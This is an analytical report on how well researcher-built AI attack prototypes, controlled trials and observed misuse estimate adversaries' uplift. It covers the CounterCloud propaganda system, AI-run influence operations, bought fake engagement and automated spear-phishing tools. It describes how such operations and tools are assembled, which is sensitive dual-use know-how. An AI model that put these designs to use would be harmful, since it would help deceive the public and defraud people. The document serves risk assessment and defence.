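# How well researcher-built attack prototypes estimate the uplift real adversaries get from AI

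## What uplift is and the three ways of estimating it

Researchers who study the misuse of artificial intelligence often build prototypes, which are working attacks or working parts of attacks. They connect a language model to ordinary software to make, for example, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), a program that finds and exploits flaws in other programs, or a system that writes and publishes propaganda. They want to learn what AI makes possible, and they normally stop short of harming anyone.

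Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that AI companies have cited fears about misuse as a reason to restrict access to their models, and policymakers have cited them as a reason for regulation. But the researcher who builds a prototype attack is seldom much like the person who would carry it out. The researcher usually has more training, doesn't fear arrest, and can stop once the demonstration works. If a researcher can build an attack with AI, what can we infer about how much real attackers gain from it?

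Controlled trials and observed use also provide evidence about uplift. In a controlled uplift trial, experimenters randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Evidence of observed use comes from AI companies, incident responders and investigators who have caught threat actors (the people and groups who plan or carry out attacks) using AI.

### Uplift as a comparison

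Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the best tools available without it. A chatbot that explains something dangerous gives no uplift to a person who would have found the same explanation just as quickly with a search engine. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) use a similar concept, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technologies. They looked at several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that the research of the time was not enough to determine the marginal risk.

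The comparison is easy to leave out. In 2023, MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which drew attention from policymakers and the press. Goldstein and Sastry argue that the exercise supported no conclusion about added risk, because nobody had checked whether the chatbots did better than Google.

Choosing what to compare the AI with is hard because the right comparison depends on the attacker. An Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), uses publicly available tools (search engines, open literature and community forums). That comparison suits novices, who have little or no training in the field, but it may overstate the AI's uplift to professionals. For cyberattacks, Goldstein and Sastry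 list three possible comparisons: specialised software such as fuzzers (programs that feed other programs odd inputs until something breaks), one person with such software, and a large team with the same software. A model could easily outperform a fuzzer without adding anything to what the team can already do.

The baseline for measuring uplift also changes over time. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. One said that any control group will have some technology available, so the result is "always relative to something". Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. Another warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which evaluators compare each new model with whatever people already use, so every increase can look small while the total becomes very large. Always comparing with the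 best non-AI tools avoids this, but that comparison becomes more artificial as AI spreads into search engines and office software.

Organisations also disagree on what "uplift" covers. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND has applied the word to any improvement in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between one model version and the next. The paper also objects that the word presupposes a gain. This is a fair complaint, because AI can leave a person no better off, or worse off if it misleads them. As used here, uplift may be zero or negative.

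### Why a difference and a ratio can disagree

In a hypothetical example, two groups attempt the same attack. AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3% among untrained people and from 40% to 60% among trained people. The untrained group has the larger relative gain, since its success rate triples while the trained group's rises by half, but the trained group gains 20 percentage points and the untrained group only 2. Either group can therefore be correctly described as the one AI helps more, depending on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference.

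If each group makes a thousand attempts, AI adds 20 successes among the untrained and 200 among the trained. If the untrained make ten times as many attempts as the trained, AI adds the same number of successes in both groups. Neither the difference nor the ratio is enough to estimate the total successes AI adds without knowing how many attempts each group makes.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a hypothetical future AI that coaches people through laboratory work. He assumes that it raises the share able to make a virus in a laboratory from about 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and from about 20% to 40% among biology PhDs with laboratory experience. The PhDs gain more in percentage points, but their share only doubles, while the bachelor's graduates' share grows elevenfold. Righetti puts the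 PhDs at roughly 150,000 people and the bachelor's graduates at 20 million, so his assumptions imply some 30,000 newly capable PhDs and some 2 million newly capable bachelor's graduates, though the vast majority of either group would never want to try making a virus.

Published trials also mix the two measures. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a RAND trial with 157 participants. On the easiest of its three attack chains (sequences of steps from preparation to harm), AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. They reported speed as a ratio. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance, and the speed figures exclude participants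 who didn't finish.

For the most capable actors, the ratio may be more misleading than the absolute gain. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue that states and similarly equipped groups may gain little relative to what they can already do, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when combined with their specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced laboratories.

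### Speed, scale and depth

AI companies that investigate misuse need a definition of uplift they can use when nobody has run an experiment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a provider report, a company's account of misuse it found on its own service. It describes uplift as a boost in capability, or "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and breaks it into speed, scale and depth. One of its cases illustrates speed. An intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another illustrates scale. A criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords left in the code. Depth is roughly how far an attacker gets into each target.

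The three headings are useful because an attacker can gain on one and not on the others. A gang that breaks into the same companies as before, only faster, has had uplift that a success rate would miss. The definition has two difficulties. First, an actor can gain a lot of capability without causing any more harm. Second, the record doesn't show what would have happened without AI, since no one can watch the same intruder do the same job unaided. Knowing that a job took three hours helps measure uplift only if we also know how long it would otherwise have taken, and that figure has to come from an analyst's judgement or from older cases.

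### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Sastry, of OpenAI, wrote their PPOu framework to distinguish what different kinds of evidence can establish. For an AI system X and a malicious use Y, the framework has three stages: plausibility (whether X can do Y at all), performance (how well X does Y) and observed use (whether people use X for Y in the real world).

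Plausibility concerns whether a harmful result can be achieved once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people play the adversary and try to get the result, if necessary with better prompts, added tools or further training of the model. Other AI models can do some of this probing. A full demonstration is not always necessary. If a model can design novel harmless chemicals, Goldstein and Sastry consider it plausible that it could design harmful ones, and they suggest leaving a safety margin for improvements that come after training. Developers can use these methods before release to reduce uncertainty about feasibility. Success settles the question, but failure is inconclusive because a better prompt or one more attempt might have produced the result. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

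At the performance stage, the uncertainty is about how reliable, cheap and easy to use the system is, and whether it beats the alternatives. Researchers study this with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), laboratory, survey and field experiments, and models of an attacker's costs. In one field experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by humans and some by a language model, to 7,132 US state legislators, whose offices answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. This goes well beyond showing that a model can write a letter, but it is still a proxy for real adversaries' use, because researchers cannot ethically give a new system to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a well-known propaganda outfit, and observe the results.

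Observing real use reduces uncertainty about who tries to use AI for harm, for what purpose and how often. The evidence comes from monitoring by AI companies, open-source investigation, journalism and analysis of incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry describe a hypothetical case in which analysts worry that terrorists will ask a model for new chemical weapons, but the terrorists instead ask for help with timing, location and communications. Only observation could reveal this, but it comes late and misses much covert activity.

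The stages do not have to run in order. Performance tests are slow and often overlap with investigations of real misuse, and red-teamers may go back after an unexpected real-world case to look for something they had not considered.

### Where prototypes, trials and observation fit

Most prototypes belong at the plausibility stage. Gupta and colleagues make the same point about qualitative red-teaming, which they value for showing that dangerous capabilities exist but do not accept as a measure of systematic uplift across a population. Some prototypes also come with costs, run times and success rates. Those figures belong to the performance stage, though they describe how a system performs when its designers operate it.

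*Principles and Guidelines* provides a template for a well-scoped claim. The template includes the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison condition and the period. A typical prototype has one research team as its population and no comparison condition, so it can't measure an effect. It shows that a particular system did a particular thing at a particular time, which can be valuable and alarming but is not an estimate of uplift.

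Expert-quality output from a model does not by itself show that the model gives its users uplift. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. In the Amazon-led study, participants without expert training wrote attack plans with or without a model, and specialists graded the plans blind. By one measure the model gave expert-level instruction in all four CBRN domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one.

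Controlled trials belong at the performance stage and have a built-in comparison. Researchers can't recruit terrorists or ransomware gangs, so students and professionals stand in for them, with different motives and much less time. Trials also have to narrow the task. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied.

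Trial results also go out of date quickly. In the RAND trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to an agent, a model that plans and carries out many steps using tools, with little human input. With models available in April 2026 and prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial had measured how much a chatbot helped a person, but the agent did the work itself, so the person's skill mattered much less. Although the researchers' demonstration had no control group or human participants, it was a better guide to what had become possible than a careful trial only months older.

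### Four quantities behind the harm

The harm from a type of attack depends on how many actors try it, how often each tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Risk modellers multiply these four quantities to get an expected yearly loss, and AI can change any of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI report, uses them to build nine models of cyberattack.

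A prototype gives the most direct evidence about an attack's chance of success, but only against the targets its builders chose. The RAND challenges had no defender watching for the intruder, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests will need active defenders. A prototype's cost and labour give indirect evidence about the frequency of attacks, since somebody can repeat an attack that costs a few dollars and needs no supervision. Whether they do depends on the bottleneck, the step that limits whether, or how often, an attack succeeds. If a fraudster is limited by the number of bank accounts available to receive money, cheaper messages will not bring in much more of it.

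A prototype built by specialists provides almost no evidence about the number of actors. One that researchers deliberately operate without specialist knowledge, as in the RAND follow-up, provides some evidence about how much skill an attacker needs, but not about how many people want to attack. Prototypes usually can't be used to estimate damage either, because responsible researchers stop before causing any.

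This would matter less if AI mainly affected the chance of success. In the nine SaferAI models, all four quantities contributed to uplift, and none played the key role. Nine security experts who made estimates for one of the scenarios also disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities. Some of that difference arises because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of actors has no such limit. Still, the experts disagreed most about the quantities that prototypes are least useful for estimating.

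### What a good estimate would get right

A prototype can be right about what the technology does and badly wrong about who will use it, so this report compares the cases that follow on five points rather than judging each one simply right or wrong.

| Point | What has to match | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Attackers can do with AI what the researchers did | A confirmed real case, or repeated success by independent testers |
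| Cost | Attackers spend about as much money, time and labour as the prototype implied | Timings from trials, criminals' prices, investigators' records |
| Timing | Real use arrives about when the prototype led people to expect it | Dates of the first documented cases |
| Type of user | The people who gain are the people the warning was about | Trials that separate skill levels, identification of attackers |
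| Harm | The gain reaches victims, at about the expected size | Financial losses, injuries, audiences reached |

Goldstein and Sastry mention an older example from computer security. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities, including the exchange of child sexual abuse material. The analysts correctly predicted that public encryption would help somebody dangerous, but they were wrong about the type of user and the harm.

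The same prototype can also lead to errors in opposite directions. It may make an attack look easier than it is for a criminal who has to avoid the police. It may also make the attack look further in the future than it is, because the next model will do unaided what took the researchers weeks of engineering.

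## Disinformation: the CounterCloud propaganda machine and real influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway what people believe or do, usually while hiding who is behind it. Its operators have to produce material, publish it somewhere that looks genuine, get it in front of people and change some minds. Language models plainly help produce the material. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023) forecast that the models would also make campaigns easier to scale, make expensive tactics such as personalised messages cheaper, and make campaigns harder to discover, because a model writes something new each time. It was still unclear whether propagandists would invest in the technology.

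A few months later, an anonymous engineer built a complete propaganda system to see whether it could be done.

### How CounterCloud worked

The engineer went by the name Nea Paw, claimed to be a cybersecurity professional, and called the system CounterCloud. According to Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023), CounterCloud took two months to build and cost less than $400 a month to run. Paw wanted to see AI disinformation "work in the real world".

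CounterCloud started from a fixed list of news sources. According to PGI, a company that investigates disinformation, these included the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and the American site The Daily Beast. Paw also gave the system political positions to promote and oppose. For the test, it favoured the United States and Joe Biden and opposed Russia and Donald Trump. A component that Paw called the gatekeeper selected which new articles to answer. A language model then wrote a counter-article, which could include invented events or history, or doubts about the original's accuracy. The system credited the piece to a fake journalist with a photo and a biography, and sometimes added an audio summary by a fake newsreader or comments from fake readers. A separate part of the system drafted replies to Twitter posts that CounterCloud opposed and picked out friendly ones to like or share.

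In the video introducing the project, Paw said that one developer had all of this working after a month, and that it then ran for three days without human involvement. Paw then rebuilt it around an open-source model, whose users no AI company can monitor or cut off. That took another two weeks, and the result worked almost as well. By the project's own figures, CounterCloud produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day, and $4,000 a month would have paid for 200 articles a day. Both levels of output come to about 67 cents an article if we count the tweets as free. The 200-article figure is therefore a straight-line extrapolation, which assumes that a campaign ten times the size needs only ten times as much text.

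No real audience saw CounterCloud's output. The website was behind a password, and the tweets appeared on that site but never on Twitter. Paw was tempted to go live, but decided that this "would mean actively pushing out disinformation and propaganda". Paw said that the content was convincing 90% of the time, but this was the builder's own impression, not a test on readers. Banias (2023), in *Hacking Reality*, a conference talk about the project, concluded that it "proves mass AI-powered disinformation is possible". The project does prove that one person can automate the writing and the fake newsroom around it, but it did not test whether anybody would read the newspaper.

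### Prototypes after CounterCloud

Paw had tested whether a machine could run a fake news site. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether models small enough to run on a personal computer could stay in character as a political persona during an argument.

Olejnik, of King's College London, wrote eight personas, each combining a political position with a manner, such as far-right, aggressive and sarcastic. Four small models each played every persona in 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In each thread, the models replied as each persona once to the original post and once to the comment that had persuaded the poster, producing 11,520 replies in total. A version of one of the four models then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance, and the average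 of the three scores was the reply's "persona fidelity".

Typical fidelity was between 4.1 and 4.3, and no model refused a request. The personas also became more extreme when they answered a counter-argument. Among far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies that the grader counted as extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. The models were much worse at keeping to the target length. When they answered original posts, at most a quarter of any model's replies came within 20% of it.

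Olejnik concludes that both large and small actors can now fully automate the production of influence content. *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), a shorter account, mentions that the tests ran on a powerful laptop. These tests are stronger evidence about production than CounterCloud because they were systematic and neither the writing nor the grading needed a company's service. But Olejnik did not set out to measure persuasion, and no people rated the replies. An automatic grader can confirm that a reply sounds like an angry partisan, but it can't determine whether a reader would find the reply convincing, be irritated by it or scroll past it.

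Olejnik's later system, IO Factory, also handles distribution. In *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik describes an AI campaign manager and a group of AI operators that develop narratives, establish a presence, publish and amplify material, check who saw it and adjust their plans. But they do this on a simulated social platform, so their success depends on how closely the simulation resembles real people, who have other demands on their attention. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) describes an autonomous health-disinformation campaign that reached more than 85,000 users in a week, but does not specify whether it ran on live platforms or in a simulation.

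### What persuasion experiments measure

These prototypes had no readers, but persuasion experiments measure how AI changes people's opinions. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, then rated it again. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

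The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points, which is a lot for politics. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points (52%) more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. CounterCloud's articles are more like the written message than the conversation.

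Small models can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, and added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised its effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Personalising the argument added less than half a point on average, so the cheap personalisation that the 2023 forecast expected may be less useful to a propagandist than it sounds. The most effective tactic was to pack the conversation with claims presented as fact, many of them wrong. The researchers estimate that a system optimised in every respect would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

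These figures compare AI with no persuasion at all, whereas uplift depends on what a propagandist could achieve without AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI out-persuaded the experts. That is a substantial uplift per conversation, and no propaganda agency could hire thousands of people as skilled as those experts.

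The difficulty is getting people to have the conversation. Participants in the British experiments had signed up for a study and had to complete two turns to be paid. Most evidently found the conversation interesting, because the average one lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Social media users aren't paid to stay, and Hackenburg and colleagues call engagement a critical bottleneck because it is unclear how many people will voluntarily sustain a demanding political discussion with an AI.

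If a conversation moves people by 10 points, but only one in a hundred of those who come across the account stay for it, the average effect on everyone who came across it is a tenth of a point. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would double that effect, but so would getting two people in a hundred to stay. In the experiments, people who disagreed at the outset moved by 15.2 points on average, well above the overall figure, but they may also be the least likely to seek out the conversation.

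There is a little evidence from outside the laboratory. Olejnik cites an unattributed field report in which AI-written comments on the forum ChangeMyView could persuade better than human ones. But people go there to have their minds changed, so they are an unusually receptive audience.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The closest real counterpart to CounterCloud was DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), who had collected the site's articles before the exposure, found in *Generative propaganda* that it switched to AI on 20 September 2023. Before then, its operators copied articles from other sites, mainly RT and the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the name of the source.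 After the switch, the articles had new wording, and some accidentally included notes from the model, one of which named OpenAI's GPT-3.

This let the researchers compare the same propagandists with and without AI. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the site's busier period before it. They used that period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain.

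The site's range of subjects also seems to have widened. The researchers measured each article's entropy, which is low when a text stays within one topic and rises as it spreads over several, and the average went from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered more of them. But the operators had also moved from a few hyperpartisan sources to Fox News and a range of Russian state media, whose articles they could now translate and rewrite to suit the political slant they wanted.

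Wack and colleagues tested whether the articles had become more convincing by showing 880 American adults articles on the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods persuaded people. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI helped the operators produce more articles, which were about as persuasive as before.

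This is unusually direct evidence of uplift in a real operation, though it is less conclusive than an experiment because the researchers can't rule out that something else changed at the site in September 2023. The operators had previously copied and pasted other people's articles, which is already very cheap, so AI may have saved them little money on each article. It did give them text that looked original and had the slant they wanted.

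The study also did not measure how many people read the site before and after the switch. DC Weekly had a major success when it helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the story, as did members of the US Congress. But Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted fictions, and think that the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real. AI may therefore have helped the yacht story by making its publisher more believable, an effect that neither an article count nor a survey would detect.

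### The Breakout Scale and the operations Anthropic found

Most investigators can't run a survey on every campaign they find, so they rate how far it spread, usually with the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, a specialist in influence operations, introduced the scale in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. Anthropic used it in its September 2026 report, which describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. The table shows where eight of them fall on the scale.

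| Category | How far the operation spread | Operations that Anthropic placed there |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake grassroots posts in Kenya |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | About 70 fake news sites; an election platform in Malaysia; a network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state propaganda institutions; fake news for rural Bangladesh; a campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
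| Four | Mainstream media carried it | A radio station in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or similar figures amplified it | None |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | None |

The operation most like CounterCloud did poorly. A French digital advertising agency ran about 70 fake local news sites for paying clients, using Claude to write articles and to rewrite genuine journalism with a political slant. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. It also ran matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake accounts that commented on their posts. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement from real people.

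Anthropic's explanation is that it disrupted the network before it could build an audience. That may be part of the reason, but the sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025, and the report covers operations that the company disrupted from December onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks to find readers.

The Malaysian platform was more ambitious. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a commercial service that combined census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 of the country's parliamentary constituencies. It ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site, and it invented dossiers about an opposition politician. Its dashboards showed millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but these were the operator's own figures, and users could set how many artificial views each target got. Anthropic found no sign that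 the material had spread to real communities.

The operations with the widest authentic reach already had an audience. In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts daily on FM. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station in 2017. Staff and contractors of the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RT used Claude to turn wire stories and Telegram posts into articles, captions and voiceover scripts. The published items that Anthropic could match to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air.

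The radio station's Category Four rating therefore mostly reflects the FM audience it had before it used Claude. AI gave it uplift in production by letting a small staff fill more airtime, but the rating would probably have been the same if people had written every script. By the same definitions, DC Weekly's network would be in Category Five because members of Congress repeated the yacht story, and that rating would also depend on people with followings of their own.

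The Breakout Scale lets analysts rate an operation without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. This makes the scale practical, but a high rating does not prove influence. The Bangladeshi operation reached Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) takes the stricter view that influence can be rigorously assessed only as a change in behaviour relative to what would probably have happened otherwise. By that standard, influence was not measured in any of the nine cases.

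A low rating on the Breakout Scale can also mislead. In the Iranian opposition case, the operators had an AI agent study roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. Such an operation doesn't need to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the scale for suiting campaigns that seek mass exposure and missing those that work through relationships and communities. The persuasion experiments found the largest effects in conversation, which is also where fraudsters use AI personas. AI may therefore help most with the operations that the scale handles worst.

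It is also uncertain how typical these nine cases are. Anthropic can see an operation while its operators are preparing it but not once it goes live, so its findings about reach depend on public sources and other companies' data. It also sees only its own users. Olejnik argues that serious operators will run open models on their own machines rather than use a service like Anthropic's, because the provider can detect them, shut them down and announce it publicly.

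Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* describes a Russian-linked network that runs uncensored open-source models itself and publishes thousands of fake stories a day. But many state-linked operators have used commercial services, including the people behind DC Weekly and the Russian and Iranian institutions in Anthropic's report. Olejnik wrote in 2025 that nobody had confirmed a significant state operation that relied on provider-hosted models. Propagandists have been less careful than the argument from secrecy implied, though the argument was reasonable.

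### What fake engagement costs

An operator without readers can buy fake engagement to appear to have an audience. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, regularly tests how easy this is. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) report the latest test in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. They published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts in autumn 2025, then paid commercial sellers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers on seven platforms. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement. On X, €10 could buy 156,000 views.

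Platforms are getting better at removing the accounts. Five weeks after the purchase, they had removed 50.4% on average, compared with about 13% in 2024. The rate varied widely by platform, from 96% on the Russian network VKontakte and 82% on X to 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok. Much of the engagement stayed up longer than a propagandist would need. After four weeks, 43% was still visible on X, 56% on YouTube, 84% on Instagram and all of it on Bluesky.

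Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also bought advertising accounts and ran ads from them. For €130 they got 206,234 views and 200 likes, which is about 63 cents per thousand views and one like for every thousand. The platforms' own advertising systems delivered these views, so they are more likely to have come from real people than views bought from a bot seller. The posts were test material, and a provocative political message might have done better. Still, the experiment suggests that showing people a post costs very little, but getting them to respond is much harder.

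The same team ran an automated system on live platforms, which Paw never did. Once set up, the system wrote posts with GPT-4o, made matching images and videos, and published them through the fake accounts without human help. For €10, it could make thousands of images or hundreds of videos. The test confirms that the automation works outside a password-protected site, but it doesn't measure genuine interest because the researchers bought the engagement.

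### CounterCloud on the five points

CounterCloud accurately showed what was feasible, even in details of its design. Like CounterCloud, DC Weekly put fictional journalists' names on rewritten news, and its operators had a model score source articles for importance, much as Paw's gatekeeper did. CounterCloud's timing was also accurate, though it gave little warning. Paw's system was running by itself in early May 2023, and DC Weekly switched to AI less than five months later, seventeen days after Business Insider reported on CounterCloud.

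CounterCloud's cost figure is plausible but incomplete. The $400 a month covered running the system, but not fake accounts, bought engagement or the engineer's two months of work. The Riga prices suggest that accounts and engagement would add little, but staff would probably add more. The Bangui operator used Claude to draft employment contracts and score employees' articles, and one of the Iranian institutions had dozens of activists repackaging official material. These operations still needed staff and used AI to get more out of them. Outsiders don't know what the operations spent. Wack and colleagues, for example, could count DC Weekly's articles but not its costs.

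CounterCloud was less informative about who would use such a system. Most of the operations in Anthropic's report belonged to organisations with clients, staff or government backing, such as advertising firms, state broadcasters and propaganda offices, rather than to individuals like the engineer who built CounterCloud on a small budget. These organisations had reasons to want propaganda, and often the means to publish it, before AI made it cheaper to write. There are some lone operators, including one person in a rural district of Bangladesh who used a custom program to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories.

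The evidence so far doesn't support the more alarming interpretation of the prototype, that large quantities of cheap text would sway the public by themselves. Thousands of articles on the French agency's sites attracted almost nobody. This is weak evidence about influence in general, because the measures are poor and quieter operations are hard to see. It does count against the idea that an operation's effect grows in proportion to its output, which people could easily infer from Paw's extrapolation from 20 articles a day to 200.

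CounterCloud was mostly right about the cost of production, but it did not address distribution. Production was also not always the expensive part of an influence operation. DC Weekly, for example, relied on copying and pasting for years.

Paw did build something for distribution, a branch that replied to people on Twitter, but never switched it on. That branch may have anticipated later influence operations better than the rest of the design did. In an analysis included in a report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, the company Cyabra found that newer fake accounts put less effort into amplifying one another and more into commenting under posts by journalists and influencers, who already have readers. AI makes this practical because it can write a fitting comment for each post in the right language. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles in the online discussion of Russian drones entering Polish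 airspace in September 2025 and judged 22% of them to be fake.

Posting such a comment also distributes it, so cheaper text may also bring more readers. Nobody has measured how many. A future prototype could test this without spreading propaganda. It would place AI-written and human-written comments on a harmless subject under popular posts, with the consent of the people who run the pages, and count the replies from real users.

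## Phishing and scams: persuasive messages in tests and fraud in practice

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link, giving up a password or paying money. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to the recipient. Unlike propagandists, phishers don't have to find an audience, because an email goes straight to the person they want to deceive. Researchers can also count clicks, which makes phishing easier to test than an influence operation. But a click is an early step in a fraud, and most of the work may come after it.

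### The 2024 spear-phishing experiment

The most widely quoted figures come from a prototype tested in a small controlled experiment. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent a personalised email. They mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models.

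The researchers recruited 101 people through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The recruits gave their university and field of work, which the tool used as a starting point. They expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for the control email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a human could correct. Each group had about 25 people, so 12% is three people and 54% is 13 or 14.

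AI did 4.5 times as well as the control email but no better than the human experts. The comparison with the experts comes closer to measuring uplift.

The control email was also easy to beat. The researchers started with spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until every email program they tested accepted it. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), explains that they kept only the text of the spam and pointed the links to their own survey. The final email invited recipients to a research workshop costing $320. The experts' email offered students work as research assistants, and the AI emails were based on the recipient's own interests. Part of the gap between 12% and 54% may have arisen because the control email asked people for money while the others offered them an opportunity.

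The experts' result is uncertain too. They wrote one email for all 24 people in their group, and in 11 copies the link accidentally extended to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The experiment is too small to show that AI and the experts were equally good.

### How AI phishing became 50 times as profitable

AI made a much bigger difference to the labour. Doing the tool's job by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, while the tool did it for roughly four cents. The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants and researched the wrong person in 4% of cases.

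Heiding and colleagues also calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They multiplied the click rate by the share of clicks that lead to a payment and by an assumed $136 for each successful fraud. They had no credible figure for that share in phishing, so they borrowed a range of 0.6% to 7.9% from legitimate online marketing. Phishing without AI made money in only one of their scenarios, which combined the highest share with Russian wages. In that scenario, the experts earned $6.10 an hour and the automated system earned $338.60, about 55 times as much.

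An average email in that scenario brings in about $5.80 whether an expert or AI writes it ($136 × 54% × 7.9%). AI's advantage comes almost entirely from time, because the calculation allows 30 minutes for each expert email and one minute for each AI email. But the experts sent the same email to 24 people. If we divide the 30 minutes by 24, each expert email takes 75 seconds, the experts earn about $273 an hour, and AI's advantage shrinks from 55 times to about 1.2 times.

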